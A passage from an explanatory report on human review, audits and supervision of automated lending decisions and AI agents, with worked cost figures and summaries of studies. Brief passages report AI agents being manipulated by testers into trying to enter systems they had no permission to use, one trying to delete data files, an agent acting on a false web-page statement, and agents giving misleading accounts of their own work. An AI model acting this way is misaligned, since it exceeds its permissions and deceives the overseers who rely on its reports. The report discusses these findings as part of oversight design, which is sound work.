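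Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, applied this to fraud alerts. Their system estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert, then assigns the alerts to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. It cut that cost by 8.4% on average, but the nine analysts were simulated. The team also warns against training the fraud model and the referral rule together, because the model then learns to perform badly on the cases that would be referred, which is a problem when the analysts are away.

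A more elaborate method can also perform worse than Chow's. Yu and colleagues tested several methods on software that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon, counting a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as a review. A Chow-style rule using simple confidence produced a loss equivalent to 0.416 reviews a day. A richer estimate of risk ranked the errors slightly better, but its loss was 0.567 because it sent more days to review. Two adapted learning-to-defer methods had losses above 1.0, compared with 0.596 for a cost-sensitive automatic rule with no reviewer. The researchers point out that the 100-to-1 weighting puts the threshold for review at a 1% chance of error, which is hard to estimate from 1,195 days of training data. Predicting river temperatures differs from lending, but the example lender's threshold for large loans is even lower.

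It is therefore important that stated probabilities match actual outcomes. In Tiwari's prototype, the raw default probabilities differed from actual default rates by 29 percentage points on average, and a standard correction reduced the gap to 6 points. A similar gap in the estimated chance of error would still be far larger than a threshold of 0.7%.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) show in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that the best threshold for referring a case also depends on the reviewers' backlog, because each new referral delays the cases behind it. A loan worth reviewing when the queue is short may not be worth reviewing when 1,200 cases are waiting. The institution learns whether the machine was right only from the cases it refers, so a few lucky results can persuade it to stop referring a type of case, and it then gets no evidence that it was mistaken. Their method therefore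 uses a pessimistic estimate of the machine's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. Whenever reviewers fell behind, it outperformed a version that ignored the queue, though the tests used exam-style questions and experts who were always right.

### What the formula leaves out

The €8 covers the reviewer but not the cost of the applicant's wait. If the delay costs large-loan applicants more than about €40 each on average, reviewing every large loan does more harm than good. Most people can wait a day for a car loan, but a property buyer who has to exchange contracts by five o'clock may not be able to.

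Other omissions make review look worse than it is. The most important is leaving harm to other people out of L. In its *Response to Consultation*, the advocacy group Better Markets argues that institutions have little private incentive to manage AI risks that fall mainly on others, such as discrimination against rejected applicants. The example lender might lose only €300 in interest when it wrongly refuses a large loan that was worth €6,000 to the applicant. If it enters only its own €300, it will calculate that the review loses €5.59 and drop it.

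Darapaneni and colleagues treat legal rights as a constraint that applies before any weighing of costs. Where the law forbids leaving a certain kind of decision to software alone, a person must take part, even if the review isn't worth its cost. European data protection law restricts decisions made by software alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions, with safeguards that include a right to human intervention.

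Some customers also want a person to consider their case, even if the decision is the same. The formula leaves out this matter of dignity. It should probably count for something, but a reviewer who clicks through a file in seconds doesn't treat the customer with much dignity either. The formula also leaves out deterrence, because a fraudster who expects a person to read the file may never apply, and the lender cannot count an error that didn't happen.

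Some losses are hard to measure in money, such as losing a home or spending a month in panic about the rent. A lender can still calculate how large those losses would have to be to justify blanket review. For small loans, the average harm of an error would have to rise from €300 to €995 for blanket review to break even. That is implausible for most shopping credit, but much less so for emergency loans to people in debt.

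### The case for reviewing whole classes of decisions

Better Markets would start from the opposite default, a strong presumption against full autonomy for AI agents that act on customers' money or make legally consequential decisions about consumers. The institution would have to justify leaving out human review, so that customers don't have to find out for themselves that nobody reviewed the decision. An agent can repeat a mistake faster than anyone can correct it, and a lender that is free to choose its own values for L, p and q can get whatever result it wants from the calculation.

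According to *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026), a similar default is workable in fraud control. The software may approve or block cases in a given score range only if recent checks of comparable cases show a low enough error rate. Analysts handle the rest. In tests on three sets of past transactions, which assumed that error rates did not change over time, the method automated 84%, 67% and 81% of cases. Total review work, including the checks, came to 24%, 46% and 43% of cases. Even at 24%, the example lender would need 114 reviewers for its small loans.

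Another objection is that the formula undercounts errors because it treats each decision separately. In a model by Darapaneni and colleagues, the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews, because one error can lead to another. If errors spread among the example lender's small loans as strongly as in the book's illustration, the cheapest policy would be to review 89% of them. According to the book, nobody has estimated the model's parameters, and the calculation also assumes, in effect, that review removes all the harm. The assumption that errors spread looks weak for loans, because a wrong refusal for one applicant doesn't usually cause a wrong refusal for the next. It is stronger for agents. In the book's example, a purchasing agent acts on a false statement on a supplier's web page and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly check. Even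 there, somebody who looked at the first few orders could have prevented most of the loss.

The financial industry replies that a review step can exist without achieving anything. GFMA (2026), an alliance of trade associations for large banks and other market firms, told the Financial Stability Board that oversight should fit the materiality of the use. For low-risk and internal uses, it prefers automated checks to manual steps that add no value. It also wants regulators to judge oversight by whether it works in practice. Its members would save wages under this approach, but the arithmetic for small loans supports it. The 475 extra reviewers would avoid €57,000 of harm a day, before counting the harm they add. The lender would save the same amount by repairing the faulty data feed in the earlier example.

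Reviewing files one at a time would also do little about discrimination that shows up only across many applicants. Better Markets cites a student-loan lender that paid $2.5 million in a 2025 settlement with Massachusetts. The lender's model used the default rates of applicants' colleges, which produced discriminatory results for Black and Hispanic applicants. A reviewer reading one of those files would have seen the model working as designed, counting a college's high default rate against the applicant.

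The Financial Stability Board's draft leans towards selective review. It ties human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The consultancy MSP Advisory objects that where the Board acknowledges that people cannot monitor agents in real time, it relaxes the control instead of redesigning it. That is a fair complaint against any institution that drops review without replacing it.

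The case for limiting review is convincing for the example lender's small loans, provided L includes what customers lose. The burden of proof Better Markets proposes is still worth keeping, because it would require the lender to write the calculation down and let an examiner challenge the numbers. Better Markets allows autonomy where there is a "compelling, documented justification". The lender could offer one for most of its small loans, but for the doubtful half of its large loans, the same calculation would favor review.

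## How well human reviewers catch machine errors

The example lender gains from reviewing large loans only because the example assumes that its staff correct half of the machine's errors and overturn just one right decision in 500. Researchers can seldom measure these rates in a real bank, since nobody knows for certain which decisions were right. They mostly compare profits, defaults or choices with and without a person involved. By those measures, people who decide loans from scratch tend to do worse than good software, but people who correct the software in a small number of cases sometimes improve its results.

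### A fair system and a biased one

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. It recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The applicants were 528 members of the public. Each received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and chose how much to return to the lender. They also did timed sums, as a proxy for job performance. The team used the results to train two kinds of program that graded applicants. The "generic" kind used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" kind did not use gender or nationality.

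Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. Some worked alone, some saw the fair program's grades, and some saw the generic program's grades along with a warning that relying on them could lead to discrimination. The bankers earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers sent back.

Despite the warning, people followed the biased program as much as the fair one, but they didn't follow either closely. Even when the program graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice. A companion paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, calls this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, and contrasts it with automation bias.

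The biased, generic program still affected who was chosen. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women. Those using the fair program showed no such preference, while those using the generic one discriminated against women and Italians. The 477 people who saw the generic grades made more than 5,700 choices, so even a slight bias showed up in the totals. A team of reviewers can therefore disagree with its software in nearly half of all cases and still pass on its bias.

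The stakes were a few euros, and the professionals had no information about the applicants beyond what the program had. The generic program was also more accurate than the other on the lending task, at 91.7% against 84.5%, although the team had no separate data to test this on. Its grades were unfair but predicted repayment well, so a banker who corrected them would probably have lost money. In interviews afterwards, participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the program.

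People may copy a biased system more readily in other settings, such as recruitment. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three people to interview from five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. Their choices mirrored the racial bias the researchers built into simulated AI recommendations.

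### Human and automated underwriting of car loans

A large American car lender launched an automated underwriting system in 2013 and kept its human underwriters. It randomly assigned each application to the system or to a human. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compared the results for about 2 million applications, which led to some 140,000 loans.

The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the machine's earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. The machine's borrowers also had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower. Part of the extra profit came from charging customers about 0.44 percentage points more interest.

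Incentives explain some of the gap. The lender required an exception and a higher rate when a risky borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Its underwriters were competing with other lenders for these loans, and they approved an unusual number of risky borrowers just below that threshold, at lower rates than the machine charged. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the threshold was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'.

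The journal version of *Rise of the Machines*, published in 2025, reports that people and the machine performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people's performance declined while the machine's stayed fairly stable. This is a problem for lenders that send doubtful cases to human reviewers, because the loans that are hard for software to predict may be even harder for people.

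The experiment shows what a lender risks if its reviewers treat each file as a new decision. It can't measure how many machine errors a reviewer would catch, because these underwriters weren't reviewing a machine's decisions.

### Lenders who improved on the software

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested something closer to review. They worked with a platform that sells credit scores to suppliers who let business customers pay later. The platform's model recommended a credit limit for each customer. A random half of 428 lenders received a slider to adjust that limit using their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation, but could still depart from it in their final decision.

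The lenders with the slider departed from the model more often, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other group's customers. But the extra discretion improved credit risk only for very opaque private firms, those with no public accounts and no social media presence. Where several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but won more sales, which may have been a deliberate trade-off. The experiment was short, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

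*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies loan officers who have the final say at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company let software decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought people back. The software now recommends whether to approve each loan, along with the amount, rate and term. A randomly assigned loan officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and then decides.

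For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the actual profit with an estimate of what the software's terms would have earned. The officers increased profit on average, but their contribution varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent. They added more when their notes recorded facts that are hard to put into a database, such as family support for the borrower or the story behind a lawsuit. This gain was about 0.2% to 0.45% of the amount lent, depending on the measure. Officers added less when they came from the borrower's home town, lagged behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, or worked at the busiest hours. The largest of these reductions was about 1.4% of the amount lent, so bad conditions for review can outweigh the gain from good information. The comparison covers only approved loans, so it misses good borrowers whom an officer turned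 away.

*Second Opinions*, a 2026 study of the online lender LendingClub, relies on the company's random selection of some borrowers for verification by a person. Reviewers raised interest rates even for borrowers whose credit profiles looked identical to those of others. The increases predicted later defaults beyond what the AI had predicted, so the reviewers had evidently learned something new. The benefit went to the lender, though, and some borrowers who paid more would have repaid anyway.

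How often a reviewer steps in also matters. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment with loan evaluators whose software was already highly accurate. Lu told Arizona State University (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the evaluators improved decisions in a small set of cases, where they noticed that the software's reasons contradicted one another. These corrections reduced wrongful refusals without adding many bad loans, but evaluators who disagreed with the software too often made decisions worse. Frequent disagreement would also make decisions worse at the example lender, whose software makes 49 right decisions for every wrong one.

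*My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared investment advice from AI alone with advice from AI and a banker at a large European savings bank. It did not find the inefficient overriding by bankers that critics of combining the two had feared.

### Earlier experiments and the 2024 meta-analysis

Less favourable results first raised doubts about human review. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether borrowers would default. Seeing an algorithm's estimate improved their predictions, but the algorithm alone was still more accurate. Participants were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the algorithm's. In a later experiment about government loans for home improvements, seeing a risk score made participants more reluctant to lend. The score informed them about the risk but also changed how much weight they gave it.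 None of the participants lent money for a living, which limits what a bank can conclude from these results.

A meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues followed in 2024. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding a person reduced performance where the AI was better than the person, but where it wasn't, the combination did better than either.

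Wilson and colleagues suggest that better models may therefore lead to worse outcomes. This claim is stronger than the data support, because a reviewer and a machine together can do worse than the machine alone and still do better than a reviewer did with last year's weaker machine. The pattern still matters for a lender whose software is right 98% of the time, since few reviewers are that accurate.

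### Why reviewers miss errors

The causes are worth separating because each needs a different remedy.

Automation bias is the best-known reason reviewers miss machine errors. A reviewer who sees "refuse" at the top of a file may look only for reasons to refuse. Anchoring is similar, in that the reviewer's own estimate shifts towards the machine's figure. A lender can reduce both by asking for the reviewer's view before showing the score, although this takes longer. Reviewers aren't always swayed, however. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in college admissions in which expert readers saw predictions that had been varied in ways that carried no real information. Their decisions hardly moved. The researchers credit professional discretion and the institution around it, and a reviewer who clears 40 files a day may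 have less of both.

Errors are also rare. At a 2% error rate, someone who reads 40 large loans a day sees fewer than one wrong decision a day on average, and none on about 45% of days. Among the confident half of the large loans, where the error rate is 0.3%, the reviewer would wait more than eight working days on average for each error. Staying alert for that long is hard, and the reviewer gains little from it. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a formal model of this and tested it by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs. In the model, people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is better, so they can get worse results with a highly accurate system than with a mediocre one.

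Time pressure reduces how much even a motivated reviewer can check. A reviewer who handles 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. The Chinese loan officers spent 30 minutes in the meeting alone, and they still contributed less at peak hours and around national holidays. At 30 minutes a case, the example lender would need 63 reviewers for its large loans instead of 25, and each review would cost €20 instead of €8. The slower review would still be better value if it raised the share of errors corrected from 50% to more than 60%, with wrong overrides unchanged.

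More time doesn't help a reviewer who has no new information. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw the same six facts as the generic program, so they could only redo its calculation, which people do less well than a program. The lenders with the slider made their gains on firms with little public data. A reviewer at the example lender therefore needs to be able to gather new information by phone, since another hour with the credit score would add little.

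Finally, agreeing with the machine is often safer for the reviewer. If a reviewer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the reviewer's name is on the file, but if the reviewer accepts a wrong refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and nobody finds out. Targets for the number of files closed also encourage agreement. Other incentives encourage bad overrides, as with the car underwriters who wanted to win bids. Changing the incentive can help, but not with everything. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to count the quality of approved loans in its officers' evaluations. After that, personal ties and approval targets did less damage and the officers made better use of what they learned in meetings, but fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more damage.

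### Approving the steps of an AI agent

An AI agent makes most of these problems worse, because the reviewer has to judge a chain of actions. Suppose the example lender uses an agent to gather documents, check income, contact an employer and prepare the payment, and the agent asks for approval ten times per loan. A reviewer with 40 loans a day then gets 400 requests and has 72 seconds for each.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe approval fatigue, in which people who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to them. Agents also produce plans, reasoning, calls to other programs and messages faster than a person can follow, and an agent's own account of what it did may be misleading. Experienced software developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

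Over the longer term, reviewers may lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. A loan officer who has spent three years approving an AI agent's files may no longer be able to assess one without the agent. Careless approvals can also affect the next version of the system if developers use them to train it on what people find acceptable.

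Mitchell and colleagues propose building in deliberate pauses at important steps, rotating staff, training them to recognize signs of fatigue, and having them regularly practice the underlying work. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programming and from self-reports. Loan officers would plausibly behave as programmers do, but a bank would have to test that on its own staff.

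### Oversight in name only

The harshest critics think much human review was never meant to work. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for cases where a company advertises a "human in the loop" without saying what that person can see, change or stop. They draw on a 2022 critique by Green, who also argues that oversight policies let agencies avoid accountability for flawed algorithms.

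European data protection law also gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer who changes nothing, because doing so may let them escape some of the limits on fully automated decisions. The EU court ruling on credit scores has made this harder for lenders.

The lending studies only partly support the charge that human reviewers simply approve what the machine proposes. People with real discretion departed from its proposals, sometimes profitably and sometimes not. The charge fits better where a reviewer has a few minutes, no new facts and a quota, but outside researchers are unlikely to get access to such workplaces.

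The Financial Stability Board's test of ability, authority and incentive to intervene helps distinguish these situations, because each of the three can fail separately. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had authority because they made the final choice, but without any private information they had little ability to improve on the advice. The car underwriters had authority and knew their trade, but the bidding gave them an incentive to misuse both. Requiring a manager's signature for every override removes only the reviewer's authority.

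An examiner can check most of this from job descriptions, bonus rules and the design of the software. The Board also wants institutions to reward the quality of oversight decisions and to assess whether their overseers are effective, which requires data on the errors reviewers catch.

### How an institution can measure its reviewers

Most institutions could start by measuring the override rate, the share of the machine's decisions that reviewers change, because their software can already log it. But the rate alone is almost no evidence of how well reviewers catch errors. The table shows four imaginary teams that each review the example lender's 1,000 large loans in a day.

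| Team | Errors corrected (of 20) | Right decisions overturned (of 980) | Override rate | Gain or loss per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | −€8 |
| Corrects half the errors, as assumed so far | 10 | about 2 | 1.2% | +€40 |
| Overturns 1.2% of cases at random | about 0.2 | about 12 | 1.2% | −€77 |
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 2% | +€112 |

The second and third teams have the same override rate, yet one is valuable and the other does more damage than the team that approves everything. A low rate might mean that nobody reads the files, or that the software is very good. If the software made only two errors in 1,000 decisions, even perfect reviewers would override only 0.2%. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers judge independently, as the experiment with the biased program showed. The Financial Stability Board sensibly uses the rate as a reason to investigate,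 and suggests looking into cases where people always approve an agent's recommendations or override them so often that something must be wrong with the agent.

A lender can measure directly how many mistakes reviewers catch by planting errors. It takes a finished file, drops a zero from the salary, lets the software refuse the applicant, and puts the case in the review queue, with a block that keeps the result from affecting any real customer. If the team catches 50 of 100 planted errors, its true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%, well above the 16% or so at which reviewing large loans breaks even. One planted file per reviewer per day would produce 100 results in four days and cost €200 a day in reviewing time. Judging an individual takes longer, because someone who catches 10 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

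Planting errors would also raise the share of faulty files that a reviewer sees from 2% to more than 4%, which may help the reviewer stay alert. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto baggage scanners. But a lender can plant only the errors it has thought of, and a dropped zero is easier to spot than a credit record that mixes up two people. Reviewers who expect tests may also become suspicious of good files, so the lender should include some files it knows are right and count how many of them the reviewers overturn.

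A blind second review can find errors that nobody had thought of. A second person decides a sample of finished cases without seeing the machine's answer or the first reviewer's, and a senior colleague settles any disagreement. After the first review, about 12 of the example lender's 1,000 large loans would still be wrong each day: ten machine errors that the reviewer missed and two correct decisions that the reviewer made wrong. A sample of 50 loans a day, costing €400, would contain about three of these errors in a five-day week. Two people can share a bias, such as a distrust of anyone with a short credit history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the known answer to a planted error.

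The lender can also test its own staff for automation bias with a version of the admissions experiment. Two equally accurate models will often disagree about the same applicant, so the lender can show reviewers one of the two answers at random. If the reviewers' decisions follow whichever answer they saw, they are relying on the machine more than on the file.

Later outcomes show whether overrides were wise, but slowly, and mostly only when a reviewer turns a refusal into a loan, because the lender can then see whether the customer repays. Suppose reviewers approve 100 applicants to whom the model gave a 6% chance of default, so about six should default. If only three do, the reviewers may have chosen well, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in seven. The example lender's team makes only about 12 overrides a day on large loans, or roughly one per reviewer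 every two days, so one reviewer would need most of a year to reach 100.

When a reviewer turns an approval into a refusal, the lender doesn't see whether the applicant would have repaid. It could learn more by lending to a small random sample of applicants its reviewers wanted to refuse, and comparing their repayments with those of approved customers with similar scores. The lender would lose some of that money, but without such a sample it can't distinguish a reviewer who spots bad risks from one who turns away good customers.

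## How system-wide supervision works and what it misses

The example lender makes 380 of its 400 daily errors on small loans, where having a person review every application would cost more than the errors do. It can still reduce those errors by supervising the system, which means staff test the software before launch, approve it for a stated use, measure how it performs and repair the faults they find. Having five employees reread a total of 200 finished applications costs €1,600 a day, compared with €152,000 for reviewing all 19,000 in real time. But the employees read each file after the applicant has received an answer, and they leave 18,800 files a day unread.

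### Listing, testing and approving the system

Supervision starts with an inventory that records the purpose, input data, current version and supplier of each system in use. The inventory also shows where several systems depend on the same thing. If the scoring, fraud and debt-collection models all use one credit bureau file, a mistake in that file can cause errors in all three. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on model risk calls this aggregate risk and treats it as something to assess in addition to each model's own risk.

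The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method built on statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows rules. The lender's scoring model is therefore covered, but its affordability check and payment program probably aren't. A lender that listed only such models could overlook a payment program that sends out the wrong sum.

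People who did not build the system then validate it by looking for where it fails. The guidance calls this "effective challenge" and says it takes expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. It does not require a separate department, on the grounds that the rigour of the work matters more than reporting lines. That is reasonable for a small bank, but a validator who reports to the head of lending will find it hard to delay a launch.

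For a credit model, the validators check the assumptions behind the design and run the model on applications that were not in its training data, including more recent ones. This can reveal overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its training data so closely that it performs badly on new data. The validators also test the model with extreme inputs and compare it with the system it would replace. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and found that it didn't consistently beat the older, simpler model. The bank also found that the training data was unlike the data the new model would process in use. It postponed the launch and kept the old model.

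AI agents need a different kind of test, because an agent can take a bad step and still produce a good final result. *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (Turner, 2026) describes a case from the Board's final report of October 2026, in which a large life insurer's testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A check of the agents' finished work might have missed this.

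The lender then approves the system for a defined use, such as small loans to salaried applicants in one country. If the sales team later offers the same loans to self-employed people, the validators' results are weak evidence of how the system will perform for them, and someone has to test it again. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent and the bank takes extra care, for instance by limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

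The approval should also specify in advance which results will count as acceptable, as the Financial Stability Board recommends where possible. Once the results are in, a team that wants to keep its model can usually find a reason to treat a poor month as an exception.

People can also approve the rules that a system applies. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An AI agent proposes new detection rules, and the bank's fraud analysts approve each one before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the system helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in half a year. The Asian Banker classes this as human-in-the-loop, the most hands-on form of oversight. But no one approves individual payments, so for customers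 it is system-wide supervision. One bad rule could block thousands of cards, so it makes sense to test each rule on past payments first.

### Monitoring errors, groups and drift

After launch, staff compare the model's predictions with what happened. If it gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 40 should default. If 60 do, the estimate was too low, since chance alone would rarely produce that many. Because defaults take time to appear, lenders also watch for early signs such as a missed first payment.

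An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose recent immigrants make 1,000 of the example lender's 19,000 small-loan applications, and the software gets 80 of those wrong and 300 of the other 18,000. The error rate is 8% for recent immigrants and 1.7% for everyone else, but the overall rate is still the usual 2%.

Lenders more often compare approval rates, because they know those immediately. A gap in approvals doesn't prove that the model is at fault, since incomes and debts may differ between the groups, but staff can use it to decide where to look. They can then compare applicants with similar finances, or check whether one input, such as the length of a credit history, accounts for most of the gap. Sometimes lenders don't know which group an applicant belongs to. US rules generally stop them from asking about race outside mortgage lending, so some estimate it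 from surnames and addresses, which introduces errors.

Staff also look for drift, a change over time in the applicants or in how well the model predicts their behaviour. The usual measure of a change in applicants is the population stability index. The lender sorts applicants into score bands and compares each band's current share, *a*, with the share it expected when it approved the model, *e*:

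PSI = Σ(a − e) ln(a/e)

| Score band | Expected share (e) | Current share (a) | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| All applicants | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Lenders customarily start to worry when the index reaches 0.1, so a value of 0.063 would not raise an alarm. But the high-risk band has grown by half, so if the example lender refuses everyone in it, its daily refusals of small loans have risen from 3,800 to 5,700.

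The usual threshold also does not account for the number of applications. With 19,000 a day, chance alone would produce an index of only about 0.0001, so 0.063 is a real change. A lender with 50 applications a day would exceed 0.1 by chance on about one day in twelve. A lender would do better to set the threshold based on its own volume and how much a shift would harm its customers.

The index doesn't show whether scores shifted because of a fault or a change in the world. More applicants may look risky because of a recession, an advertising campaign or a program that drops zeros from salaries. The index can also stay at zero while the model's scores become less accurate. If the credit bureau swaps the records of a good borrower and a bad one, their scores change places, but each score band keeps the same share of applicants. If unemployment rises, applicants may default more often than last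 year's applicants with the same scores.

### An audit of the small loans

Suppose a fault raises the error rate on small loans from 2% to 3%. The fault adds 190 wrong decisions and €57,000 of harm a day, but it may not show up in the default figures for months. Employees can find it sooner with an audit, in which they take a random sample of finished applications, decide them again using the original documents and a phone call where needed, and count the software's mistakes.

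The sample has to be large enough to tell a fault from bad luck. The lender chooses a false-alarm rate, which is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, and a power, which is the chance of an alarm when the fault is there. For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 90%, the standard approximation gives

n = [2.33√(0.02 × 0.98) + 1.28√(0.03 × 0.97)]² / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 2,960

The numbers 2.33 and 1.28 are the normal distribution values for a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fault. Among 2,960 audited cases, the lender should find about 59 errors if nothing has changed and about 89 if the fault is present. It raises the alarm at about 77 errors.

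| | 200 audits a day | 1,000 audits a day |
|---|---|---|
| Days to audit 2,960 cases | 15 | 3 |
| Extra wrong decisions by then | 2,850 | 570 |
| Extra harm by then | €855,000 | €171,000 |
| Employees needed | 5 | 25 |
| Cost a day | €1,600 | €8,000 |

The larger audit costs €6,400 a day more and saves €684,000 each time such a fault occurs, so it pays for itself if these faults occur more often than about once every 107 days. If they occur once a year, the cheapest sample is about 240 cases a day, close to the size of the smaller audit. More frequent testing also produces more false alarms, roughly one a year if the lender tests every three days and one every four years if it tests every 15.

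These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they hold only if the fault begins on the day the sample does and the auditors spot every error. If the fault begins halfway through the sample, a week of normal cases dilutes the result. If the auditors find only half the errors, as the lender's reviewers do, the audit has to distinguish a measured error rate of 1% from one of 1.5%. That takes about 6,000 cases, or 30 days at 200 a day, and the fault will have caused 5,700 extra wrong decisions by then. Planted errors are as useful for testing auditors as for testing reviewers.

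Even without an alarm, the audit gives the lender errors to investigate. At the normal error rate, auditing 200 cases a day finds about 60 errors in 15 days. If half of them come from the same data feed, the lender should notice the pattern.

### From the alarm to repayment

An alarm seldom shows what has changed, only that something has. In June 2026, members of the AI Consortium, a group of firms and experts convened by the UK authorities, proposed four steps for handling unfamiliar failures, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). A firm works out what type of failure has occurred, looks for signals of it, identifies the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contains it with controls prepared in advance. Containment is the urgent step at the example lender, because every day of diagnosis costs customers another €57,000.

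The lender might send the affected applications to employees, restrict the software to the loans it still handles well, or stop it altogether with a kill switch. A temporary adjustment to the scores may also be enough. The Financial Stability Board treats such measures as stopgaps until the institution updates, rebuilds or retires the system. The lender then needs to validate the repaired version, since a hurried repair can introduce a new fault.

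Before the lender can repay the affected customers, it has to find them, which is difficult. The 3,000 cases it audited in 15 days contain only about 30 of the 2,850 extra errors. The other 2,820 or so are among 282,000 applications that nobody has read. The practical way to find these errors is to rerun all the applications through the repaired software and see which decisions change. This works only if the lender kept the original inputs and knows which software version made each decision.

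Rerunning the applications won't find most of the lender's ordinary errors, because the software will make them again. It made about 5,700 such errors in the same 15 days. The applicants they harmed get no remedy unless they appeal or happen to be in the sample.

An apology and a new offer may come too late for a customer the lender wrongly refused. A customer who borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate can ask for the difference, which the lender can calculate from the two contracts. The harm from a missed rent payment that led to an eviction notice is much harder to quantify. The lender also has to decide what to do about people who received loans they couldn't afford, who may need lower payments more than compensation.

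### What the averages hide

Some applicants suffer much more than the €300 average harm, and for them 15 days is far too long. An applicant who was refused €600 for rent on the first day of the fault will probably have lost the flat, or borrowed at a very high interest rate, before the auditors count the 77th error. System-wide supervision can shorten the delay for later applicants, but it does little for the first ones affected.

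Audits may miss rare errors. If the software confuses two people in one application out of 10,000, it harms about two small-loan applicants a day. An audit of 2,960 cases would have about a three-in-four chance of including none of these errors. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the lender would have to audit about 30,000 cases, which takes 150 days at 200 a day.

Errors that fall on a small group are also easy to miss, but the lender can do more to detect them. Suppose 190 of the daily small-loan applicants are self-employed and a software update raises their error rate from 2% to 30%. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.28%. A random sample of all small loans would need about 34,000 cases, or 170 days, to detect the change with the same power and false-alarm rate. If the lender instead sampled 16 self-employed applicants and raised the alarm at three errors, it would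 have a 90% chance of detecting the fault that day. This works only if the lender has already identified self-employed people as a group worth sampling. A sensible audit therefore draws some cases at random and some from groups that are small, vulnerable or affected by a recent change.

The biggest gap is that the lender does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An auditor can discover that the software misread a refused applicant's salary, but cannot discover this. The lender therefore has repayment data only for the people the model approved. A falling default rate may mean that the model's predictions have improved, or just that it refuses more people. If the lender trains the next version on those approved customers, the data will not show that a group the old model wrongly refused would have repaid, unless the lender grants some of the refused loans at random.

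No lender can see by itself that its competitors are making the same mistake, so only a regulator or a shared supplier is well placed to notice. The June minutes of the Bank of England's consortium distinguish between failures that spread within minutes, such as an outage at a shared supplier, and errors that build up slowly across firms and may become visible only when somebody compares the firms. If ten lenders buy the same flawed income estimate, each may find that its error rate is within its own limits, even though all ten refuse the same applicant with an unusual job.

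### AI that monitors other AI

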